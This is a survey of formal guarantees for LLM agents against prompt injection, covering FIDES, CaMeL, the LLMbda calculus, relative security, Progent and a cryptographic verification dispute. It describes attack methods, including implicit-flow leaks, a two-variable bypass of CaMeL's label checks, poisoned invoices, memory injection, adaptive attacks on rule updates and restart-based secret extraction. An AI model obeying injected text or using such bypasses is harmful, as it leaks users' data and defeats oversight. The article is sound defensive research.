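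The notice is public and the conversation is trusted, so both policies allow either email. Explicit secrecy also holds, because when the merger is on, the only call that sends anything is "send the notice to Alice", and repeating that call with the merger off has the same effect. Yet Alice learns about the merger if she knows how the assistant chooses between the emails.

Noninterference, a stronger property, rules this out. It requires that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets, even when the agent is free to choose differently. Here the agent emails Alice if the merger is on and Bob if it is off, so the public outcome depends on the secret and noninterference fails. This kind of flow, in which a decision carries the information, is called an implicit flow.

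A single decision can leak more than one bit of a secret. If an action needs to satisfy only one of the two policies, a hijacked assistant is allowed to send a public notice to anyone. An attacker with 1,024 addresses would learn ten bits from which address the assistant chooses, and more from each further email.

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. They argue that enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding any call that may change something public once the agent has made a call that may have read something secret. An assistant that had opened one confidential email could then not write to an outsider for the rest of the task, even about something unrelated. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data in Android apps, also settle for a weaker guarantee than noninterference.

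Implicit flows are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an attack in which an outsider shares a page that mixes genuine and invented personal records and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent writes nothing secret, but it reveals which records are genuine by refusing to delete them. On live email and document accounts, the attack leaked 34.7% when a language model checked the agent's work for privacy violations. It leaked nothing when a tool-level check outside the conversation inspected every write and share, although that check also calls a model for some decisions.

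Tracking implicit flows is also easy to get wrong. CaMeL does follow some of them, and it blocks a program that emails an outsider if the user's bank balance is above a threshold. Garby and colleagues found a way round the block that uses two variables, `rich` and `tmp`, both public and set to true at the start:

1. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.
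3. If `rich` is still true, the program sends the email.

If the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2, so `rich` stays true and the email goes out; if it is low, `rich` becomes false and no email is sent. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it, so in the high-balance run `rich` still counts as public and the email leaks information about the balance. Garby and colleagues have proved a form of noninterference for their own agent language.

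### What the guarantee assumes

**Information-flow control depends on correct labels.** AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injection tasks targets it. This gives a clean test of the enforcement, but nobody deploying an assistant knows in advance which fields attackers will use. They also used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely.

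Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. This version treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. This default is unsafe, and Microsoft has asked developers whether to change it. FIDES also labels everything from a private GitHub repository as trusted, so hostile text that an employee pastes into one would count as trusted.

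User messages, tool descriptions, the models and the developer's standing instructions all have to be trustworthy. If a user pastes a hostile email into a request, FIDES treats the text as the user's own. A malicious tool can also carry instructions in its description, which the planner reads before any tool runs.

Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A monitor that checks only the labels present before the call finds no confidential data and allows it. Their monitor adds the label of whatever the tool is about to read, then checks again using the actual result.

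**The attacker must have no side channels.** The model of secrecy leaves out the timing of calls and the length of network packets.

### What an attacker can still do

The sender of the hostile email can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the isolated model to return an empty summary. In one AgentDojo attack, the injected text makes the assistant recommend a particular place to visit, which they say FIDES does not protect against. The text still keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could mark it for the reader or a stricter policy could block it.

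The attacker can also supply a false value for an action the user wants. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that contains the attacker's account number. When the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, every step of the plan is what the user intended, but the money goes to the attacker. The strict action policy would stop this payment because the account number is untrusted. But the version that Costa and colleagues tested for bank transfers would allow it, because that version ignores the labels of the arguments and checks only whether the call itself is trusted. Checking the arguments as well would block payment of every emailed invoice, including legitimate ones, unless the user approved it or the assistant could look up the account number in a trusted record.

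### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's four environments against a fixed attack written with knowledge of the agent's tool names. The table gives the number of successful injections they confirmed by hand and the average share of user tasks completed without an attack. The basic planner puts everything into the conversation, as in the example run.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful injections (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed (o1) |
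|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% | 61% |

Hiding text is not enough by itself. The planner can still open a variable and obey what it finds, and only the policy check catches the resulting call. With the checks off, FIDES allowed 21 injections, no better than the tool filter, which allowed 20.

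The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks. AgentDojo's own code counted 3 against FIDES with the checks on. That code can count an attack as successful even when the policy blocks the agent's call, which is plainly a scoring error. But Costa and colleagues also excluded attacks that only change text and attacks whose goal their policy permits, such as adding an event with no participants to the user's calendar. Their finding that no attack got past the policy is therefore narrower than a finding that no attacker achieved anything.

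Costa and colleagues report that, when both planners run with the checks on, FIDES has a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with the reasoning model o1. With o1, FIDES's rate is about 23 points lower than that of an unprotected agent.

Most of that loss comes from the tasks rather than faults in the system. In banking and Slack, over 40% of the tasks are data-dependent, meaning the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which looks exactly like an injection unless the file is trusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the dual-model pattern has no solution for tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data.

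Hiding data from the planner can also lead to poor decisions that break no rule. One task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Without opening the transaction descriptions, the planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the planner had read only trusted data.

### Later planners and human approvals

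Many deployed agents ask the user to approve every consequential call, and an agent without policy checks needs these approvals to be safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, from many of the same researchers, argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control because they ignored these approvals. A fairer comparison lets every agent ask for approval and counts the requests. Agents with labels ask only when a call fails the policy.

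The paper's system, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES. The planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a compliant plan. It must state why it needs a hidden variable before opening one. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which is treated as trusted from then on, so one endorsement of an email listing ten tasks replaces ten approvals.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The number of approvals is the total over all successfully completed tasks.

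| Agent | Tasks completed, approvals allowed | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every consequential call | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic planner with labels and policies | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia needs far fewer approvals than FIDES here and completes about as many tasks, but the gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without any approval (42.5% against 50.3%). Prudentia also cost more to run in the workspace environment with GPT-4o, at an average of 3.9 cents per task, against 1.7 for FIDES and 1.0 for the basic planner with labels.

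Endorsement concentrates the risk in one decision. A user who endorses the email with ten jobs and overlooks an eleventh, planted by an attacker, has authorised that one too. The tests do not measure how often users would make this mistake, because they count approvals on harmless runs and assume that people would stop any malicious call. On another benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, but the user tasks there are only posting a comment or upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read untrusted text.

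Girrens and Wang use a stricter design, in which the planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs and never sees a result. Labels track decisions as well as data, so an action that depends on an untrusted answer is also labelled untrusted. On AgentDojo, turning on these checks reduced successful attacks to 0% and completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute the drop in completed tasks mainly to legitimate plans that pass outside data to sensitive tools. CaMeL's checks cause a similar drop, halving the number of banking tasks it completes, according to Garby and colleagues.

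A related problem grows with the length of a task. Because labels only become more restrictive, one secret or untrusted item can restrict everything that follows, which researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents, without language models, to test how much a better arrangement of the team would help. When every agent could pass data directly to every other, fewer intermediate agents handled secrets and fewer calls became restricted. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But no arrangement eliminated label creep, and in a fully connected team the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. They conclude that systems also need ways to lower a label safely.

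One way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) does this with a method calibrated on past runs. On AgentDojo, with a small open model as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and wrongly dropped a label in 3.9% of episodes. It kept the labels on almost all the attacks. The labels now rest on a measured error rate, so the policy check remains exact but the labels it checks may be wrong.

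Kravchenko and colleagues keep the labels conservative and give the agent ways to continue after a refusal. The agent can read untrusted data in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discard the copy and keep only an answer of a fixed form. It can also request permission that covers only one exact call. In their tests on workplace tasks and a security benchmark, agents with these controls completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs.

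## Noninterference, relative security and permission rules compared

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which still lets an agent reveal a secret through its choice of actions. The LLMbda calculus provides a form of noninterference, which also covers leaks through those choices. Relative security requires only that an injection add no leaks beyond those the user's own task would have allowed. Permission rules limit which tool calls an agent may make but guarantee nothing directly about secrets.

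### The LLMbda calculus

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents designed by Garby and colleagues. Its programs can send the model a message, read the reply, run code that the model writes, and copy or clear the conversation. Every value carries a label, which the interpreter (the software that runs the programs) passes on at every step. A step also takes on the label of the decision that led to it, so the language tracks leaks like the one in the merger example, where the choice of recipient reveals the secret.

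The main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, and each word in the name matters.

Noninterference here means that if two starting points look the same to an observer who can see only data up to a certain label, the results must look the same to that observer too.

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so two runs can differ without any leak. The comparison is therefore probabilistic, and each outcome must have the same probability in both cases. If the assistant emails Alice half the time whether or not the merger is going ahead, then whether it emails her reveals nothing about the merger.

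The guarantee is termination-insensitive because it lets a secret affect whether the program finishes. The interpreter halts a run when a step would break the label rules, and whether it halts can depend on a secret.

Each starting point gives a probability μ(q) to every outcome q the observer can see. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if the program sometimes fails to finish. Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if there is a third set ω, also adding up to at most 1, with μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q. By the theorem, any two starting points that look the same to the observer lead to compatible probabilities.

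Suppose that when there is no merger, an assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to email Alice or Bob. The table lists two ways it might behave when there is a merger.

| Case | Emails Alice | Emails Bob | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Merger, program A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Merger, program B | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Program A meets the definition, because ω can be 50% for each email. Program B does not, because ω would need at least 90% for Alice and 50% for Bob, which is more than 100% in total.

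Program A still leaks something, since an email to Bob reveals that there is no merger. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on such leaks. Half the sum of the differences between the outcome probabilities is at most the average chance of not finishing. For program A, both figures are 25%. If a program always finishes, the outcome probabilities must be equal, so it leaks nothing.

A leak through stopping matters more when an attacker can cause repeated runs. CaMeL restarts a failed program from a loop that its label tracking does not cover, and Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the restarts to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. In their own agent, Randori, the retry loop is part of the labelled program. It tests each plan on simulated tools, where an error reveals nothing about the user's data, before running it on the real state.

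The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label is too high for the observer and returns an empty value. This interpreter never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities from both starting points. Skipping a computation also avoids any halt inside it, so every visible outcome is at least as likely as in the real interpreter. The imaginary interpreter's probabilities are therefore the ω that the definition requires.

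### What the LLMbda proof covers

The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run, and it does not require the model to resist injections. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The interpreter is also written in Lean, and the version they proved correct is the one that calls the model. In the proofs, the model is an unknown source of text, and the probabilities of its replies depend only on the conversation so far. The proofs do not cover the code that makes the network request.

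The tools are also part of the program. In the banking tests, for example, "send money" is a function that changes a simulated account. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation and would prefer a model of the language that included external tools. As with FIDES, the labels must be correct. Developers must also put a label check in front of each sensitive tool.

A program, like a user of Prudentia, can endorse untrusted data. It does so with an explicit `endorse` command. A second theorem shows that endorsing data never weakens the secrecy guarantee. However, the planning model decides where to endorse, and if a plan endorses hostile text, that text passes the trust checks.

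This happened in the tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on the same pair of tasks. The user asked the agent to make a payment following instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. With `endorse` turned off, the labels block this attack, but the agent completes fewer tasks (26 instead of 31 out of 48 with one model, 30 instead of 36 with another).

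The other 1,294 runs make the labels look more effective than they were, because in 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attacker's goal needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Only the other 47 pairs test the label checks.

### Relative security

Noninterference is too strict for an assistant that is supposed to disclose things. If the user wants it to answer every meeting request with their free times, anyone who sends a request learns something private. A developer could specify what each task may release, but would have to do so for every task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys outside text. The approach comes from research on processors that execute instructions ahead of time, a behavior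 the Spectre attacks exploited.

An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker can send it the same messages in two runs and see different results depending on which secret it holds. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting from the same memory, also leaks every pair that the agent leaks. The attacker may need a different message to make the reference agent leak a pair.

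Suppose the assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker's email says "send your calendar" and the model obeys, nothing new leaks, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal that code.

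Dongol points out a gap in the definition. Suppose an assistant replies "yes" or "no" when someone guesses a secret code, and an injection makes it send the whole code. For any two codes, an attacker could guess one and use the reference agent's answer to tell them apart. The definition therefore accepts the injection, although the reference agent gives only one yes-or-no answer and the hijacked agent sends the whole code. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects the injection because the attacker's message to the reference agent cannot depend on the secrets.

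Under this definition, a change that looks safe can also make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a report to the attacker by design, and an injection sends the same report by another route. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the developer then removes the tool that the plan uses to send the report, the reference agent reveals nothing, and the injection counts as a new leak. A verdict therefore applies only to one combination of plan, tools and monitor.

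### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor rule that withdraws tools as soon as untrusted text is about to enter the model's context. For the email assistant, a run with a fence goes like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and a trusted planner writes the steps before the agent reads any mail.
2. The agent asks to read the inbox. The monitor allows this and withdraws the send tool.
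3. The hostile email enters the context, and the model tries to send out the payroll file.
4. The monitor refuses the call, and the agent carries on with the summary.

Dongol proves that such an agent is relatively secure for every plan if the fence withdraws every tool that an injection can call and nothing restores those tools. This holds even if the model obeys any text it has read. The proof matches each hijacked run with a reference run. A refused call sends nothing out and leaves the monitor unchanged, so the reference agent can wait during the call, and the attacker sees the same messages from both agents. The fence theorem also holds for uniform relative security.

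The timing of the fence matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan withdraws the send tool after reading the email but before reading a secret. The agent still leaks, because an injected call made before the withdrawal can send out data from an earlier session that was already in the agent's memory. An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor returns them while the old email is still in the context, the model can then follow instructions in that email. The monitor can safely return them at the start of a fresh session, provided the model keeps nothing from the old one.

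A real attack on ChatGPT shows why that last condition matters. A web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loaded into later conversations. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence that treats the stored memory as trusted fails, because the instruction is still present when the tools become available again in the new session. The fence theorem applies again if loading the memory counts as reading untrusted text.

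The theorem does not account for tasks that a control prevents. An assistant with a fence on its send tool cannot reply to an email after reading it, but this doesn't count against it because the reference agent can't reply either. A monitor that refuses every call also passes, just as a guard that blocks everything is sound. A claim of relative security therefore needs a separate measurement of how many tasks the agent completes.

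The proof also assumes that each injected instruction the model obeys is a single tool call, and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem therefore does not cover a model whose decision to obey depends on a secret or on the monitor's earlier refusals. The second case seems realistic to me, since agents usually see an error when a call fails and then try something else.

If an obeyed instruction can be a whole program, a fence on calls is not enough, because the program can copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. Dongol proves a version of the result for this case. That version requires the monitor to fence reads as well and to discard any changes the program makes.

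### Approving a tool or an exact call

User approval lets an assistant reply after reading untrusted mail, but it matters a lot what the approval covers. Dongol models an assistant that reads an email, shows the user a reply and sends it once the user approves.

If the approval covers the tool, it permits the next send call, whatever that call contains. After the user approves the reply but before the plan sends it, the model obeys the instruction in the hostile email to "send the private data", and the private data goes out. That call also uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the reply the user wanted.

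If the approval covers the exact call, the monitor compares the whole message with the one the user approved. An injected call can get through only if it is identical to the approved reply, so the attacker can only send the user's reply early. Dongol proves this secure against every injection that uses the send tool, as long as the model eventually stops obeying injections. All of the user's replies also go out eventually.

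This result assumes an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages. The same agent is not relatively secure against an attacker who can also time them. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step earlier than usual, so the attacker learns from the timing whether the two match.

### The 25 cases

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdicts on the other six depend on the attacker's view or on some other assumption. These examples show how the verdicts go:

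| Agent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May send one message, and the plan sends it before reading mail | Secure | No permission is left for an injected message |
| May send one message, and the plan sends it after reading mail | Leaks | The injected message can go first |
| May fetch only one approved web address | Secure for two given emails | One injected call is refused, and the other carries no secret |
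| Sends "1" or "0" depending on an isolated model's answer | Leaks | The answer can depend on private notes |
| Marks outside text, as Spotlighting does | Depends | Secure only if the model respects the marks |

Six of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example. One of these is for the agent that may fetch one web address. A different injection could make that agent fetch the approved address if a secret is 0 and try to fetch a forbidden address otherwise, so an attacker who sees whether the call went out learns the secret. The other four verdicts cover broader classes of attack, either through their own proofs or through the fence theorem.

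Four of the six conditional verdicts depend on what the attacker can see, such as timing, refused requests or which page the agent reads. Another depends on whether an injected program's changes persist, and the last on whether the language model respects the marks. No proof can settle whether it does, because the attacker in Dongol's formal model chooses which texts the language model obeys, and can include marked text.

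Relative security and explicit secrecy also differ on the agent that sends "1" or "0". Explicit secrecy accepts this agent because it never sends the notes themselves, while relative security rejects it. Relative security accepts the assistant that answers meeting requests, and explicit secrecy rejects it.

Dongol checked the definitions and proofs in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, in about 31,600 lines. AI models wrote much of the proof text. These proofs are about a mathematical model of an agent, whereas the LLMbda proofs are about the program that runs.

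Several problems are outside Dongol's framework:

- Attacks that make the agent act without leaking anything. An injection that deletes the user's files can pass.
- Side channels such as network traffic patterns.
- Mistakes by the planner. If it writes a plan that sends payroll data to an outsider, the reference agent leaks the data too.
- Tools whose answer depends on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker.
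- Agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

The last exclusion rules out many agents now in use, including the basic planner in the FIDES tests.

### Permission rules and Progent

Permission rules don't need a fixed plan. Progent, a system from 2025, checks each tool call against rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as "send email only to the user's manager". Ordinary code runs this check before the call takes effect. A monitor can enforce this kind of policy without error, so Progent can support the claim that no call outside the current rules takes effect, provided that every call goes through the check. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the rules are right, and a language model usually writes them from the user's request.

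The rules can also change during a task, when the agent needs something the original rules did not allow. Progent checks changes with a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old rules refuse. Suppose the old rules allow email to any company address and the new ones only to the manager. No such call exists, so the solver proves that the change only narrows permissions. If the new rules add an outside address, a message to that address is a counterexample, and Progent can ask the user to approve the change.

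The solver's proof covers every possible call, but it shows only that the new rules are narrower than the original ones. If the original rules let the assistant email anyone, the new ones may still allow that.

### Progent's test results

Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent's designers reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The designers also attacked the model that updates Progent's rules, in a simulation where the user approves every change, and succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

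Narisetty and colleagues ran a small independent test with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, using the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. They repeated the test three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, so that the model updating the rules would allow it. The test used Progent's default setting, in which updates can widen the rules as well as narrow them.

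| Environment | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Excluding the workspace tasks, where no attack works on this model, average attack success fell from about 39% to 6%, and to 4% with the adaptive attack. The remaining successes presumably used calls that the rules allowed, since the check refuses all others. Completed tasks fell by more than a third overall, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

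Narisetty and colleagues draw only a weak conclusion. They tried one adaptive attack on one weak model, without an automated search for better attacks. The adaptive attack may have done worse than the ordinary one because its politer wording made the agent less likely to obey it. The same small model also wrote the rules, whereas Progent's designers used GPT-4o. They did not test the attack that matters most for permission rules, which reaches its goal using only allowed calls, but they name this as the next study. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own product on the same approach.

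Progent did much worse in the tests reported in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On MCPTox, a benchmark where tool descriptions contain hostile instructions, attacks on agents with Progent succeeded between 8.8% and 46.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 32.5% to 86.9% without a defence. On another benchmark, PASB, the range with Progent was 62.5% to 80.0%. These figures are for the most successful group of attacks in each benchmark. Li and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own system, and the result for a rule-based defence depends heavily on the rules it is given. Even so, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo does not imply a low rate for other attacks.

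PACE also has a gap between what its designers proved and what they tested. It combines permission checks with a check on how untrusted or secret data could reach a tool call. The full guarantee applies only to a version whose final action must preserve both checks. Li and colleagues say clearly that all the published experiments use another version, which can restore a call that one check blocked if the other approves it. The low attack rates are therefore not results for the version with the full guarantee.

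### Rules that read what the attacker writes

A fixed rule that ordinary code applies is only as trustworthy as the data it reads. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) studies this in automated security scanners, which send a test attack to a website and then apply a rule to decide whether the attack worked. If the rule is met, the scanner's report describes the weakness as "confirmed by observation", which sounds more reliable than a language model's opinion.

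An attacker who controls part of the website's response could forge the evidence for 9 of the 15 rules that Fujiyama and Shamim examined. All nine relied on something the attacker could write or influence, such as the response's text, status code or timing. The other six relied on a secret the tester had generated, a signal sent back to the tester by a separate route, or an independent check of what the server had stored.

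One rule looks for words such as "password" in a page that anyone can open without logging in. The sentence "no password is returned to the client" reassures a human reader, but it made simple versions of the rule report a leak in 88% of the cases tested. Five rewritten versions, including ones that parsed the page's structure, were also open to forgery. An attacker needed to control about 2% of the response to fool the rule, but typically 50% to fool one of eight small language models acting as judges.

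Fujiyama and Shamim then predicted from the source code which of 16 further rules an attacker could forge. Under their original definition of what the attacker could do, 13 predictions were correct. All 16 were correct after they also let the attacker insert line breaks.

Their remedy was to base the decision on evidence the attacker can't write, or to require a second signal. This cut the success rate of forgeries from 97% to 0%, but the stricter policy confirmed only 18% of the 39 weaknesses that the original rules reported. The remedy also fails if the attacker runs the website being scanned, because the scanner then sends its secret values to the attacker.

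The study did not test permission rules, but its criterion applies to them with one adjustment. A permission rule can check the recipient of an email that the agent tries to send, even though an attacker can influence that recipient. This is safe if the rule compares the recipient with a list the attacker cannot change, because the email goes to the address the rule checked. A rule that accepts an emailed claim of approval is unsafe because an attacker can forge the claim.

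Rule updates can let an attacker get past a check that was previously safe. Progent's list of permitted recipients starts from the user's request, which the attacker can't write. If the model then widens the list after reading an email the attacker wrote, the attacker has influenced the list as well as the recipient. The solver can detect that the list has grown, but not whether the reason was genuine.

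### What each mechanism guarantees

The table compares the mechanisms. Progent has two rows because its check on calls and its check on rule changes support different claims.

| Mechanism | Property | What it holds for | Main assumptions | What it leaves out | Machine-checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Explicit secrecy | Every run of one fixed type of agent, with any tools | Correct labels; trustworthy user messages and tool descriptions | Secrets revealed by the choice of action; timing; false summaries | No |
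| LLMbda calculus | Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference | Every program in the language, including code the model writes | Correct labels and checks on sensitive tools; replies depend only on the conversation | Leaks through whether a run finishes; bad endorsements; real external tools | Yes, in Lean, for the interpreter that calls the model |
| Fence | Relative security | Every plan, and every injection that makes a single call to a withdrawn tool | The monitor sees every call and read; the attacker cannot see refusals; the model obeys on a fixed schedule | Hijacking without a leak; side channels; planner errors; lost functions | Yes, in Isabelle, for a mathematical model |
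| Approval of exact calls | Relative security | Every injection that uses the send tool, in one modelled assistant | As for the fence; the attacker cannot write the approvals; the model does not obey forever | As for the fence, including what timing reveals | Yes, in Isabelle, for a mathematical model |
| Progent's check on calls | No call outside the current rules takes effect | Every call that goes through the check | The check sees every call and reads the rules correctly | Wrong rules; harm done with permitted calls | No |
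| Progent's check on rule changes | The new rules allow nothing that the old rules refused | Every possible call, for one pair of rule sets | The solver and the translation of rules into logic are correct | Whether either set of rules is right | Yes, by the solver, for each change |

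## What a proof leaves out, and systems that mix proof with learning

A machine-checked proof covers only the properties its makers specified and the parts of the system they included. The proofs for the LLMbda calculus, for example, do not cover the code that contacts the language model. The verification boundary separates what is proved from what users must trust without proof. In 2026, a dispute over a cryptographic library revealed faults on both sides of such a boundary.

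### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen's libcrux is a library of cryptographic algorithms written in Rust. For parts of it, Cryspen's engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a function should compute, and use F*, a language for programs and proofs, to show that the code matches the specification for every input. One of the algorithms is ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is designed to resist quantum computers. The messaging service Signal uses Cryspen's version. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025) that it is "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence". This means the code never crashes, always computes the right answer, and doesn't let secret values affect which steps it takes.

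Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software examined libcrux and a second Cryspen library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine are in unverified code, and four are in the specifications and proofs.

One of the nine is in hpke-rs, which can encrypt a long series of messages under one key. The cipher also needs a nonce for each message, a number that must never repeat under the same key. It turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits and combines the stream with the message. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains how the nonces came to repeat:

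1. The library derives each nonce from a message counter, which it stores as a 32-bit number. The counter can't go above 4,294,967,295.
2. The code checks the counter against a limit, but the limit is higher than any 32-bit number, so the check never stops anything.
3. After 2^32 messages the counter returns to 0. In the builds that programmers use for testing, Rust halts the program at this point. In release builds, which customers run, the program continues.
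4. Message 4,294,967,297 gets the same nonce as message 1, and therefore the same stream K.

An eavesdropper now has P₁ ⊕ K and P₂ ⊕ K, where P₁ and P₂ are the two messages and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. Applying ⊕ to the pair cancels K and leaves P₁ ⊕ P₂, so anyone who can guess one message can read the other. With AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, the attacker can also recover the key that authenticates messages and then forge new ones. RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories for Rust software, rates the fault 9.3 out of 10. The practical danger depends on traffic, since a program that sends a thousand messages a second under one key would reach the repeat after about 50 days, while one that sends a message a second would need 136 years.

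This fault does not contradict any proof about the cipher. A verified cipher correctly encrypts a message with whatever nonce it receives, and here unverified code chose the nonce.

One of the four faults inside the boundary concerns rounding. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers to d bits, which the receiver then expands. Under the US standard, the expanded value of y is 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program rounds to the nearest by adding half the divisor before it divides, so here it should add 2^(d−1). Cryspen's specification instead adds 1,664, which is right for the compression function just above it, where the divisor is 3,329. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", gives examples of the result.

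| d | y | Cryspen's specification | US standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The two disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses, not all five as Symbolic Software states. When d is 11, they agree on about 69% of inputs, including zero.

The Rust code always used the correct constant, so a proof that it matches the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build settings listed this part of the code among modules whose proofs F* accepts without checking, while the project's status page described its correctness as proved. Contrary to Symbolic Software's argument, completed proofs would not have shown the code correct against the wrong definition in this case, because the correct code did not match it.

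The other three faults inside the boundary are similar mistakes. The specification of ML-KEM encryption leaves out a conversion step that the code performs. A lemma (a smaller statement used in a larger proof) states that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that, for the signature algorithm ML-DSA, a definition of multiplication computes x times x instead of x times y. A setting hid that definition from the solver, and the proofs relied instead on unproved statements about how multiplication behaves.

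### What each side is right about

Bhargavan replied for Cryspen on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the faults in the specifications and proofs after this reply.

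His best evidence comes from HACL*, an older library that libcrux partly reuses. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is about 1% of the total. Proofs evidently remove most bugs from the code they cover.

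Kobeissi's list shows the same pattern. The faults outside the boundary made the running software compute wrong answers, but Symbolic Software does not report that any of the four faults inside it did. One of the outside faults, a mix-up over byte order, caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol. Another disabled a check in the code that verifies ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the code should reject any signature containing a value of 130,994 or more. A doubled constant raised the limit to 262,066, but no value can exceed 131,072, so the check rejected nothing. Cryspen fixed the error in March 2026.

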